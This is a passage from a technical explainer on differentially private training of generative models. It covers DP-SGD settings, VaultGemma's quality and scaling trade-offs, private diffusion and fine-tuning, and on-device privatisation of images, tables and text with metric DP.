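For a billion parameters, √d is about 31,600, so with σ = 0.6 the noise is about 19,000 times as long as the clipping limit C. Dividing by the batch size reduces this to about 19 times C for a batch of 1,000 and about 0.04 times C for a batch of 500,000. The average of the clipped gradients has length at most C, and reaches it only if they all point in the same direction, so with a batch of 1,000 the update is almost entirely noise.

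This comparison somewhat exaggerates the damage, because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and partly cancels over time, while the useful part of the gradient keeps roughly the same direction. Adding hidden units lengthens the noise vector, but Abadi and colleagues found that doing so did not reduce a small network's accuracy. They suggest that larger networks may tolerate noise better.

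Taking more steps reduces noise much less than using larger batches does. Averaging independent noise shrinks it by the square root of the number of draws, so the average of 500 noisy updates with batches of 1,000 contains about 1/22 as much noise as one such update. One update with a batch of 500,000 processes the same number of examples and contains 1/500 as much noise. By contrast, McKenna and colleagues note that training without privacy gives roughly the same result with many small batches as with fewer large ones, up to a certain batch size.

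Experiments confirm that private training needs larger batches. Gaponov and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million parameters on a fixed amount of text. Without privacy, batches of 32 to 64 sequences worked best. At ε = 8, the best size was between 1,024 and 4,096, depending on the optimiser. For an image classifier with 2 million parameters, adding privacy raised the best size from at most 256 to between 5,000 and 10,000. In both cases, the best batches were about large enough to bring the length of the noise down to the clipping limit. The researchers' theory does not explain this pattern, so the pattern is only a rule of thumb. Batches can also be too large, because a fixed amount of text then allows too few steps. Batches of 16,384 allowed only 36.

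A larger batch also increases q, which weakens the amplification. At first, σ needs to rise only slightly to keep the same ε, but eventually it has to grow in proportion to q√T/ε. Since q = B/n, the noise in the average, σC/B, is then proportional to C√T/(nε), which doesn't depend on the batch size. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that this happens at a batch size of roughly n√(ε/T), or about 200,000 for 10 million examples, 10,000 steps and ε = 4. Beyond that size, only more data, fewer steps or a larger ε reduces the noise. McKenna and colleagues likewise found that extra computing power sometimes brought almost no improvement without more data or a larger privacy budget.

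For VaultGemma, the same formula gives a batch size of more than 50 million, a hundred times what Google used. Computing power therefore limited the batch size well before privacy would have. No processor can hold half a million gradients at once, so Google's 2,048 chips processed each batch in 64 rounds and added up the results before each update.

### Choosing the settings

Ponomareva and colleagues recommend starting with the largest batch size and number of epochs that the developer has the compute to run. The developer then finds a good learning rate without noise, chooses C, calculates σ from the target ε, and finally tunes the learning rate again with noise.

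A low clipping limit C discards information about the size of each example's gradient and can turn the average gradient in a wrong direction, while a high limit adds unnecessary noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. Ponomareva and colleagues instead train without noise at several limits and take the smallest one that only slightly reduces quality. Gaponov and colleagues prove that clipping mainly shortens the average gradient, and that the error in its direction depends on how much the examples' gradients differ. A higher learning rate can make up for the shortening. With plain SGD as the optimizer, if C is low enough to clip every gradient, halving C and doubling the learning rate leaves the update and its noise exactly the same. Developers can therefore choose an approximate value for C, as long as they tune the learning rate afterwards.

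Advice on batch size has changed since 2016. Abadi and colleagues found that a batch size of about √n worked best in their experiments with small networks. For VaultGemma, this rule would give about 113,000, less than a quarter of the size Google used.

The developer also has to choose the number of steps, T, in advance, because σ depends on it. For a fixed σ, ε grows roughly with √T as long as ε is small, so four times as many steps require about twice the noise to keep ε the same. Longer training at the same ε usually helps up to a point. The developer may stop early, but cannot simply continue past the planned end, because each further step increases ε.

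The best learning rate depends on the optimiser and the noise. In language-model experiments by Gaponov and colleagues, Muon's best rate under DP rose from 0.05 for batches of up to 512 to 0.2 for batches of 8,192 or more, while Adam's hardly changed. To estimate the best rate for VaultGemma, Google trained smaller models at seven rates for each combination of model size and noise, then fitted a parabola to the losses.

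Unlike the other settings, δ does not appear in the training code. A finished run satisfies many pairs of ε and δ, with a smaller δ giving a larger ε. δ affects the noise only because the developer fixes it before calculating the σ that meets the target ε. VaultGemma's δ is slightly above 1/n if the dataset has about 12.7 billion sequences, whereas the usual advice is to keep δ well below 1/n.

Choosing settings by experiment can itself leak information. If a developer trains 20 models on private data and releases the best, the choice depends on all 20 runs. Ponomareva and colleagues mention a case with small classifiers in which the trial runs were not private and the chosen settings could reveal unusual records. Tuning on similar public data avoids the problem.

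Where no such data exists, the developer can make every trial private and count its privacy loss. Adding up 20 runs at ε = 1 gives ε = 20, but a tighter bound is possible if the developer releases only the best model. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) proves such a bound for developers who draw the number of trials at random, though ε can still double or triple. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, this bound does not apply if the developer uses earlier results to choose the next trial, as many tuning programs do. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) derives a smaller privacy loss for tuning when every trial uses DP-SGD, and observes that many developers ignore this loss. Gaponov and colleagues, for instance, leave their search out of the stated ε = 8. A published ε often covers only the final run, so comparisons need to account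 for how the developer tuned the model.

### Protecting users instead of examples

The algorithm above protects one example at a time, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document can fill several sequences, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. For a sequence that occurs seven times, the simple conversion gives ε = 14 and a much larger δ.

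To protect everything a user contributed, the developer can limit each user to k examples, run DP-SGD as before and calculate the privacy loss from removing all k at once. The simple conversion multiplies ε by k, as if the user's examples always appeared in the same batch, which random sampling makes unlikely. If k = 20 and q = 0.001, about 2% of batches contain at least one of the user's examples, and only about 0.02% contain two or more. *Differential Privacy Regularization* (2024) describes an accountant by Charles and colleagues that uses this to calculate a much tighter guarantee.

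The trainer can also sample users instead of individual examples. It combines the gradients of each sampled user's examples into one update, clips that update to length C, sums over users and adds noise with standard deviation σC. One user can then change the sum by at most C, however many examples they have. In a variant called DP-FedAvg, the trainer takes several ordinary SGD steps on each user's data and clips the resulting change in the parameters. Ponomareva and colleagues report that this usually gives a better model than combining gradients, but the trainer must also tune a second learning rate and the number of local steps, and the best C depends on both. Developers mostly use DP-FedAvg for training across devices, but it also works on a central server.

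Charles and colleagues compared sampling users with sampling examples for language models. Sampling users tended to work better when privacy requirements were strict or computing power was plentiful. Sampling examples could work better when users had few examples each or computing power was scarce, according to *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025).

Sampling users makes the batch-size problem harder, because B in the noise formula now counts users. For a billion parameters and σ = 0.6, a step with 10,000 users has noise almost twice as long as the clipping limit, even if each user contributes hundreds of messages. Reducing the noise to 0.04 times the limit takes about 500,000 users per step, which a company with a few thousand customers cannot provide.

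### Which parts of a GAN need noise

In a language model or a diffusion model, the network that generates the output also trains directly on the private data, so DP-SGD adds noise to the updates of every parameter it trains. Parameters pretrained on public data and then frozen need no noise. In a GAN, only the discriminator, the network that competes with the generator, trains directly on real records.

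The usual design therefore clips only the discriminator's gradients and adds noise to them, as *Private GANs, Revisited* (2023) explains. The generator learns only from the discriminator, so it has the same privacy guarantee by post-processing, and ordinary code can train it. *Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Network* (2018) used the same argument. *Differentially Private Releasing via Deep Generative Model (Technical Report)* (2018) rejected adding noise to both networks because the competition between them makes it hard to calculate a tight bound on the privacy loss, and the excess noise would damage the result.

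*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (2021) describes a different design, GS-WGAN, which trains the discriminator without noise and protects only the gradient that passes from it to the generator. For images, this gradient has one number per pixel instead of one per parameter, so the noise vector is much shorter. The developer can release the generator but must keep the discriminator secret, because it was trained on the real records without protection.

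## What DP-SGD costs in model quality and computing

DP-SGD lowers a generative model's quality and increases the computing needed to train it. A language model trained from scratch with DP-SGD performs roughly like a non-private one from 2019. Quality drops much less if the developer starts from a model pretrained on public data, but the privacy guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data.

### VaultGemma

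The best evidence on training from scratch comes from VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google released in September 2025 with ε ≤ 2 per 1,024-token sequence. Google trained it on the same web pages, code and scientific articles as the larger Gemma 2 27B. According to the paper *VaultGemma*, Google kept the sequences short to free computing power for larger batches.

The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

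| Test | Task | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Multiple-choice school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions without answer options | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Guessing would score about 25% on the first two tests. VaultGemma falls furthest behind Gemma 3 on TriviaQA, which depends on knowing particular facts, and answers fewer than a third as many questions correctly. Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier, though GPT-2 is clearly ahead on HellaSwag.

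Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also has a newer architecture and training recipe. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) also compared VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture but has about twice as many parameters. They asked each model to write encyclopaedia articles, split the articles into single claims and used another language model to check the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, against 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though the Wikipedia articles on these topics did not exist when OpenAI trained it. The automatic checker agreed only moderately with human judges, but human judges in a related fine-tuning experiment also rated the non-private model higher.

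In return, VaultGemma showed no detectable memorisation in a test where every non-private Gemma model reproduced some of its training text. Google took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Both exact matches and continuations that differed by at most 10% counted as memorisation. The test covers only one kind of prompt, so it supports the formal guarantee but cannot replace it.

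VaultGemma still appears to be the largest language model trained from scratch with DP. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, mentions fine-tuning models with several billion parameters, but the only privately pretrained model it names is VaultGemma. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still uses VaultGemma as its example of private pretraining.

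### Repeated documents and repeated facts

VaultGemma's guarantee protects individual sequences, not whole documents or people. According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but it can usually supply one that appears in many. Developers want this for general knowledge, but it is a problem if the repeated fact is someone's home address.

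Ignoring δ, a single sequence can change an attacker's odds by a factor of at most about 7.4. For the seven copies that Google's sampling allowed, ε is 14 and the limit rises to about 1.2 million. The guarantee also weakens for a long diary that fills many sequences. Google therefore recommends a guarantee per user wherever the developer can tell which data belongs to whom.

The guarantee also does not cover the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Google built it without DP and reused it from earlier Gemma models.

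DP-SGD makes rare public facts hard to learn for the same reason that it hides rare secrets. Ramesh and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 for 15 epochs on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per epoch, or 900 in total. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even with 900 appearances. These thresholds depend on the model, the dataset and the batch size. VaultGemma, which was trained with far larger batches, learned some facts at ε = 2.

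When a private model has failed to learn a fact, it often states something false instead. Ramesh and colleagues found that models fine-tuned with DP spread their probability over more possible next tokens, which makes wrong names and dates more likely. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, does not always reveal this problem. On many topics, the private models had better perplexity than the non-private one but made more false claims. A developer who needs accurate facts should therefore test factual accuracy directly.

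### How data and computing power buy back quality

McKenna and colleagues measured how the loss of a privately trained language model depends on the number of parameters d, the number of training steps T and the noise-batch ratio σ/B. This ratio is the noise in the averaged gradient relative to the clipping limit, and it is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for VaultGemma.

The researchers trained BERT models, which fill in missing words instead of writing text, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. They used 18 noise levels as well as no noise. Every run had batches of 1,024 sequences. To predict results for other batch sizes, the researchers assumed that the loss depends on σ and B only through their ratio, since privacy noise usually outweighs the chance differences between batches. To predict longer runs, they fitted the curve

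L = E + A / T^α

for each model size and noise level. Here E is the loss that an endless run would approach, while A and α describe how quickly the loss gets there. They then interpolated between the measured sizes and noise levels.

A developer can use the result to plan a training run. Training takes about 6 · d · B · S · T operations, where S is the number of tokens per sequence. The developer lists combinations of model size, batch size and steps that require the same number of operations. For each one, a privacy accountant calculates the σ that meets the target ε, and the fitted function predicts the loss. Many combinations have nearly the same predicted loss, so the developer can choose a smaller model that needs less computation to run after training.

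For a given amount of computation, the best model size is much smaller with DP than without it. With 10²² operations, it is about 100 million parameters with DP and about 10 billion without. For ε between 1 and 10, private training typically needs 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual recommendation of about 20 for ordinary training.

VaultGemma fits this pattern. Its training processed about 53 trillion tokens over four passes through the data, or about 53,000 per parameter. The compute formula gives about 3 × 10²³ operations for this run. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same amount of computation would train a non-private model with about 50 billion parameters. Google planned the run with a refined version of the scaling law, and the predicted loss was within 1% of the actual loss.

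DP-SGD wastes most of its computing power when its settings are copied from ordinary training. McKenna and colleagues compared three ways to use 10¹⁹ operations on data from 10 million people. The one closest to ordinary practice, a model with 335 million parameters and batches of 1,295, gave very poor results at most values of ε. A run with well-chosen settings matched the best of the three with a fifth of the computing power.

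Extra computing power stops helping at a point that depends on the amount of data and on ε. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss levels off at about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. More data alone also helps little if the batches are small, because σ is already close to the lowest value that the privacy target allows. Increasing data and computing power together works much better than increasing either alone.

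McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, ε ≈ 10 and about 10²³ operations. For the same amount of computing, an ordinary scaling law recommends about 20 billion parameters and 2 billion examples. The private estimate is rough because it extrapolates from smaller BERT models. It also assumes that each person contributes one sequence. VaultGemma could reach ε = 2 partly because each of its roughly 12.7 billion sequences counts as a separate unit. A company that wants to give each user the same guarantee has far fewer units, however much its users write.

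### A lower limit on the noise

Developers might hope to improve quality by finding a better privacy analysis that permits less noise. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove a limit on this. They consider one pass through a shuffled dataset, divided into T equal batches, so that each example appears in exactly one step. Then at least one of these inequalities must hold:

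σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln T) or κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln T)).

κ measures how much better than guessing an attacker can do at telling whether a given example was in the data. Guessing gives a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate that add up to 1, and the best attack brings this sum down to 1 − √2 · κ or less. For T = 5,000, if σ is below 0.24, the best attack's error rates add up to at most about 0.55. An attacker who uses it and starts from even odds would be right at least 73% of the time.

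In the proof, the attacker knows the clipped gradients of all other examples and subtracts them from each noisy update. This leaves only noise at each step, except that one step also contains the target's gradient if the target was in the data. The attacker measures what is left in the direction of that gradient and scales it so that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. This gives T values, one for each step, and the target's presence raises one of them by 1/σ. The largest of T such noise values is typically not much above √(2 ln T). If 1/σ is larger than this, the raised value tends to stand out, so the attacker only has to check whether the largest value is unusually high.

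The theorem assumes this worst-case attacker, who also sees every update, and a target whose gradient reaches the clipping limit. It covers only one epoch. Ertan and van Dijk extend it to Poisson sampling, where the lower bound on κ is about 37% smaller.

The threshold for σ falls very slowly as training gets longer. With batches of 256, it is about 0.24 for the 1.3 million images of ImageNet and 0.17 for a dataset of 5.8 billion images. Noise at the threshold does not provide useful privacy. Ertan and van Dijk calculate that, with 50,000 images and batches of 128, it gives an ε of at least 19.5 after one epoch and at least 219 after 25.

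They also tested how this much noise affects accuracy. A small-photo classifier's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 43.4% after 25 epochs with batches of 128. With batches of 512 and slightly more noise, it fell only from 79.5% to 61.9%. The researchers had chosen most of the settings for training without noise, and both batch sizes are tiny for private training. The experiments therefore show that adding noise to an ordinary setup substantially reduces accuracy, but not how well a carefully planned private run could do.

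The theorem limits σ, but a model's quality depends mainly on σ/B, so larger batches can reduce the effect of the noise. VaultGemma's σ of 0.614 is nearly three times the threshold of about 0.22 for one pass through its data, yet its huge batches kept the noise in each update small. The theorem also does not rule out moderate guarantees with noise below the threshold. For 100 million examples and δ = 1/n, such noise implies only that ε is at least about 1. The theorem leaves open whether other training methods could do better, and whether an attacker who sees only the finished model could learn much less.

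### Image models

Researchers first tried DP-SGD for image generation mainly with GANs, which are hard to train even without noise. The generator learns only from the discriminator, so noise in the discriminator's gradients also makes the signal that trains the generator less reliable. Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Diffusion Models*, argue that noise and clipping can worsen GANs' usual instability and mode collapse, in which a GAN produces only a few kinds of image. A limited privacy budget also limits the number of training steps available to recover from these problems.

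Unlike a GAN's generator, which is trained against a second network that changes during training, a diffusion model has the fixed task of removing noise from images. It also generates an image through many small corrections, each easier to learn than producing the whole image at once. In a test on simple two-dimensional data, the diffusion model had to learn a much smoother function than the GAN's generator did.

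In ordinary diffusion training, the trainer adds noise to each image once per step, at a randomly chosen strength. The resulting loss varies a lot with this choice. Ordinary training averages out the variation over a very large number of steps, but with DP each step uses up some of the privacy budget. Dockhorn and colleagues therefore make K noisy copies of each image xᵢ and average the losses:

lᵢ = (1/K) · Σₖ λ(sₖ) · ‖D(xᵢ + nₖ, sₖ) − xᵢ‖².

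Here D is the network, nₖ is the noise added to copy k, sₖ is the strength of that noise and λ(sₖ) is a weight. The variance from the choice of noise falls as 1/K, so using 16 copies reduces the standard deviation to a quarter of what it is with one copy.

Averaging the gradients from an image's K copies before clipping does not weaken the privacy guarantee. Each image still contributes one gradient of length at most C, so neither the sensitivity nor the sampling rate changes. Training does require more computation, since the network has to process K copies of every image.

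The researchers tested the method on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistical features of generated and real images; lower scores are better. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, their model had an FID of 23.4, compared with 56.2 for the best earlier method. A classifier trained only on the generated digits recognised 95.3% of real ones, up from 81.5%. But handwritten digits are among the easiest images to generate, and private diffusion models still do poorly on more complex ones.

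*From Easy to Hard* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2025) improved on this method by teaching the model rough shapes and colours first. Its system, DP-FETA, repeatedly draws a random sample of private images, clips each one, averages them and adds Gaussian noise. One image can change the average only slightly, so a trusted server can release a blurry but usable average with little loss of privacy. The diffusion model trains first on these averages and then on the real images with DP-SGD. The total ε covers both stages. Li and colleagues report that, on average across four image datasets, image fidelity was 33.1% better than with the earlier diffusion method and usefulness for other tasks was 2.1% better.

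Pretraining on public images can help too, but the benefit depends partly on how closely those images resemble the private ones. DP-FETA was competitive with publicly pretrained models, particularly on private images unlike the available public data. It could therefore suit medical scans or other specialised images that have no good public substitute.

### Fine-tuning a public model

Most developers of text models can avoid private pretraining by starting from an existing model. Its parameters already encode grammar and many facts, so private training only has to add what is new in the user data. Developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices, so DP-SGD adds noise to far fewer gradient values.

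Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, tested this at the software company JetBrains. They fine-tuned Mellum, a code-completion model with 4 billion parameters, on the company's internal code. The non-private version learned from 8 million examples. The private one learned from only 80,000, because training stopped when it had used up its privacy budget of ε ≈ 30. Higher scores are better on all three measures:

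| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned without DP | Fine-tuned with DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the real code (ChrF++) | 69.3 | 75.3 | 74.8 |
| Rating by a language model | 0.676 | 0.753 | 0.730 |
| Longest run of matching lines | 0.532 | 0.643 | 0.613 |

The private model kept 92% of the improvement on the first measure and 70% to 73% on the other two. On those two, its differences from the non-private model are several times larger than the stated margins of error, although Grigorenko and colleagues call the differences on all three measures statistically insignificant. Their description is plausible for the first measure. The result is still good for a model trained on a hundredth of the data.

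The researchers also attacked both models to find out which code they had trained on. They measured the probability that the attack gives a random training example a higher score than a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. This fell from 0.901 without DP to 0.606 with it. But the study has no non-private model trained on the same 80,000 examples, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from DP and how much from shorter training. At ε = 30, the formal guarantee allows an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of about 10 trillion, so the evidence for this model's privacy comes almost entirely from the attack the researchers tried.

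Fine-tuning with DP may teach a model few new facts at smaller ε. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. For articles about AI products too recent to appear in GPT-J's pretraining data, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With DP, the share was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, slightly lower than before fine-tuning. Results were better for science topics, many of which were probably covered in the pretraining data.

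Better control of clipping and noise may recover some quality. In *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) trained a second program to adjust the clipping limits and σ during fine-tuning. They report an average 5.6% improvement in usefulness over other private methods, with 71% fewer steps, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. But the program uses batch losses and gradient lengths that have no added noise. Their formula for the privacy loss covers only the noisy gradients, so the true ε may be larger than the stated one.

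The main objection to private fine-tuning is that it does not protect people whose data was in the pretraining set. The model may already have memorised their phone numbers, for example, and fine-tuning with DP-SGD does not erase them. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, especially if anyone can download the parameters and search them for memorised text. McKenna and colleagues add that much pretraining data comes from the internet, often without its authors' explicit consent. Publicly accessible data can still be sensitive, for example if someone has leaked it.

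A company that only wants to protect its own users' messages can reasonably accept this limitation, provided those messages were not also in the pretraining data. If they were, the fine-tuning guarantee does not cover what the model had already learned from them. Ramesh and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing a model with openly available pretraining data and testing it on articles written later. Developers who start from a model with undisclosed training data usually cannot check for this overlap.

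## Privatising each record on the user's device

In record-level privatisation, all privacy protection happens on the device, before the server receives any data. The developer must therefore choose the data format, limits and noise in advance, and these choices largely determine how much useful information reaches the server.

### The procedure

The developer makes the first three decisions once, for all devices. Each device then carries out the rest.

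1. Fix the record's format, such as a 28 × 28 greyscale picture, a table row with certain columns or a text of 20 tokens. Devices crop or pad their records to fit.
2. Fix the range of every value and a limit on the size of the whole record. Devices clip anything that exceeds them.
3. Choose a mechanism, work out the sensitivity that these limits imply and calculate the noise from it.
4. Add the noise once, on the device, and store the result.
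5. Send the noisy record and nothing else about it.
6. Delete the original from the upload path, which includes the upload queue, temporary files, logs and crash reports. Users can keep their own copy of the photo or message.

The developer must not adapt the limits to individual records. If a device added less noise to dark photos than to bright ones, the amount of noise would reveal the brightness. Unless devices pad every message, length leaks too, because a noisy message of 12 words shows that the original had 12.

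Step 4 matters when an upload fails. The device should then resend the stored noisy record. If it drew fresh noise, the server could average the two versions and remove some of the noise.

### A worked example with images

In a 28 × 28 picture whose pixels range from −1 (black) to 1 (white), each of the 784 pixels can change by 2. The ℓ1 sensitivity is therefore 784 × 2 = 1,568, and the Laplace mechanism must add noise of scale 1,568/ε to every pixel. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2,200, more than a thousand times the difference between black and white.

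A developer can also choose a tolerable amount of noise and accept the ε that results. Noise of scale 8 gives ε = 1,568/8 = 196. Its standard deviation is 11.3, more than five times the difference between black and white. Reshetova and colleagues added this noise to handwritten digits and tried two denoising methods, neither of which recovered the originals. This result is mildly reassuring, but an ε of 196 guarantees practically nothing against a better attack.

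Gaussian noise is smaller because the ℓ2 sensitivity is only 56. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the formula that Reshetova and colleagues use gives a standard deviation of about 228, which is roughly a tenth of the Laplace figure but still far too large to leave a recognisable picture.

The better remedy is to reduce the sensitivity before adding noise. Reshetova and colleagues first apply the discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns with different frequencies, with a coefficient for the strength of each pattern. Most pictures have only a few large coefficients, so the transform lowers their ℓ1 norm. For example, an all-black picture has 784 pixels of size 1 and an ℓ1 norm of 784. After the transform, it has a single nonzero coefficient of size 28, so its ℓ1 norm is 28.

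The device then sets the smaller coefficients to zero and projects the rest onto an ℓ1 ball of radius 140, which means replacing them with the nearest set of coefficients whose absolute values add up to at most 140. Two such sets can differ by at most 280, so noise of scale 8 now gives ε = 280/8 = 35 instead of 196. The device must add noise to all 784 coefficients, including those set to zero, because the positions of the zeros depend on the picture.

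The projection loses detail. It shrinks every coefficient toward zero by the same amount, and sets any coefficient smaller than that amount to zero. Thin strokes, sharp edges and textures depend on many small coefficients, so they disappear first, while the remaining patterns lose contrast. Pictures already inside the ball are unchanged, so simple pictures lose less than detailed ones. Adding more users averages out the noise but does not restore the missing detail. Reshetova and colleagues chose the radius by checking that one held-out digit remained recognisable. A developer with real users should make this check on public pictures.

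More complex pictures need a larger ε. For small photos of clothing, with noise of scale 7, limiting the sensitivity to 700 reduced ε from 224 to 100, and limiting it to 550 reduced ε to 79. Even for digits, Reshetova and colleagues report that models trained on records with an ε below about 25 produced very noisy or badly eroded images. An ε of 35 still allows an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

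### Tables and categories

For a column with a fixed list of values, such as a US state, the device can use generalised randomised response, which extends the yes/no version to m possible values. It reports the true value with probability

exp(ε) / (exp(ε) + m − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the other values at random, all with equal probability. With 50 states and ε = 1, the report is true only 5.3% of the time, and each wrong state has a probability of 1.9%. Making half of the reports true would take ε ≈ 3.9.

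For a long list, the device can instead send a separate noisy yes or no for every possible value. Changing the true value changes two of these answers, so each gets ε/2. The error in each count no longer grows with the length of the list. But at ε = 1, a device would on average report more than 18 wrong states, and it might omit the right one. Such a report is useful for counting, but ordinary training code can't read it as a table row.

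A row with several columns is harder to privatise usefully, because a generative model has to learn how the columns relate to each other. Suppose a row contains one of 10 age groups, 50 states, 2 sexes and 100 diagnoses. If the device treats the whole row as one of 100,000 possible values, it reports the true row with a probability of 0.0027% at ε = 1. If it instead splits the privacy budget and randomises each column with ε = 0.25, all four columns are correct only 0.0023% of the time. Sending one randomly chosen column at the full ε = 1 gives better counts for that column but no information about relationships between columns. In practice, using coarser categories and fewer columns helps. For numerical columns such as income, the device can group values into ranges, or clip them and add Laplace noise.

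### Learned compressed representations

The cosine transform is the same for every kind of picture. A neural network trained on public data, called an encoder, can often produce a shorter description that suits the records better. The device runs the encoder on a record, then clips the resulting list of numbers and adds noise. A second network, the decoder, turns the noisy list back into a record. The privacy guarantee depends only on the clipping and the noise, so it holds however good or bad the encoder is.

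Igamberdiev and Habernal (2023), in *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy*, built such a system for text from BART, an existing encoder-decoder language model. BART describes each token with 768 numbers, so a 20-token text becomes a list of 15,360. DP-BART clips every number to between −0.1 and 0.1, which gives an ℓ2 sensitivity of 2 × 0.1 × √15,360 ≈ 24.8. They then cut the list to 3,640 numbers, about a quarter of its original length, and retrained the model on public text to make up for the loss. This lowered the sensitivity to about 12.1 and halved the noise for a given ε. Even so, at ε = 500 the noise on each number is more than four times the clipping limit.

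An older system of this kind, ADePT, did not satisfy its stated privacy guarantee. It limited the ℓ2 norm of the list but added Laplace noise, which must be scaled to the ℓ1 norm. For a list of 1,024 numbers, the calculated sensitivity was too low by a factor of √1,024 = 32. Its developers had also trained the encoder and decoder on the same texts that they later privatised. The model memorised some of these texts and could reproduce them despite the noise.

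Privacy in practice also depends on what the device sends. In *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could match a privatised text to the right one of two possible originals. When there was little noise, an attacker who saw the noisy lists from ADePT or DP-BART succeeded almost every time, while one who saw only the decoded text did little better than guessing. Both outputs have the same formal guarantee, but the decoder discards information that an attacker could use. Sending the compressed list instead of the text gives the server more information to learn from, but an attacker can exploit that information too.

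### Replacing words with their neighbours

Text has so many possible values that standard local DP is extremely demanding. Igamberdiev and Habernal note that even 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can form 10⁶⁰ different sequences, and the mechanism has to make any two of them hard to tell apart. Many text methods therefore use a weaker guarantee, metric DP. *Guiding Text-to-Text Privatization by Syntax* (2023) traces it to location privacy, where the aim is to hide a user among nearby places but not among all places on Earth. For a distance d between inputs, metric DP requires

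Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε · d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

Word-level methods measure distance with an embedding, which assigns each word a list of numbers so that words with similar meanings are close together. The device adds random noise to each word's embedding and replaces the word with one whose embedding is near the result. "Cough" might become "fever", or something less related if the noise is large. *BRR* (2021) describes an efficient version for devices and explains that standard local DP would need extreme amounts of noise for each word.

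The ε of metric DP is not comparable with the standard ε because its meaning depends on the distance between words. Suppose ε = 10. If two words are 0.5 apart, the output can change the odds between them by a factor of up to exp(5), or about 150. If they are 6 apart, the factor is exp(60). Metric DP thus hides which of several similar words the user wrote but may reveal the topic, so it may not protect a user who wants to hide that a message is about an illness. The value of ε also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying the embeddings and the noise by 10 leaves the output unchanged but turns ε = 10 into ε = 1. To get a standard ε for one word, the developer has to multiply the metric ε by the largest distance between any two words in the vocabulary.

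*The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum, 2022) raises further objections. The privacy loss adds up over the words, so the total for a text of n words can be up to nε. Metric DP hides this growth, because the distance between two texts is the sum of the distances between their words and so tends to increase with length. The output always has as many words as the input, so the guarantee covers only texts of equal length. Word order also stays the same, and sentence structure alone can identify an author.

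Words missing from the vocabulary are another problem, because the device cannot add noise to a word that has no embedding. Leaving the word unchanged violates the privacy guarantee, and removing it changes the length of the text. Unusual names and account numbers are among the strings most likely to be missing. A safe implementation has to replace every missing word with the same placeholder before adding noise.

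Mattern and colleagues tested word replacement on film reviews by ten authors. An attacker who knew the method trained a classifier on privatised reviews to identify the author. A second classifier judged whether each review was positive. Each classifier scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it does no better than guessing. Lower perplexity means more natural text.

| | Original text | ε = 6 | ε = 8 | ε = 10 | ε = 12 |
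|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the author | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Judging the sentiment | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 44.5 | 5,003 | 3,544 | 1,414 | 512 |

At every ε, the method removed a larger share of the useful signal than of the author's identity. The privatised text was also poor training material for a language model. At ε = 8, about one word in six changed part of speech, which usually makes a sentence ungrammatical. An attacker who had trained only on original reviews scored just 0.20 at ε = 8, which made the method look much safer, but a developer should not count on attackers being unaware of the method.

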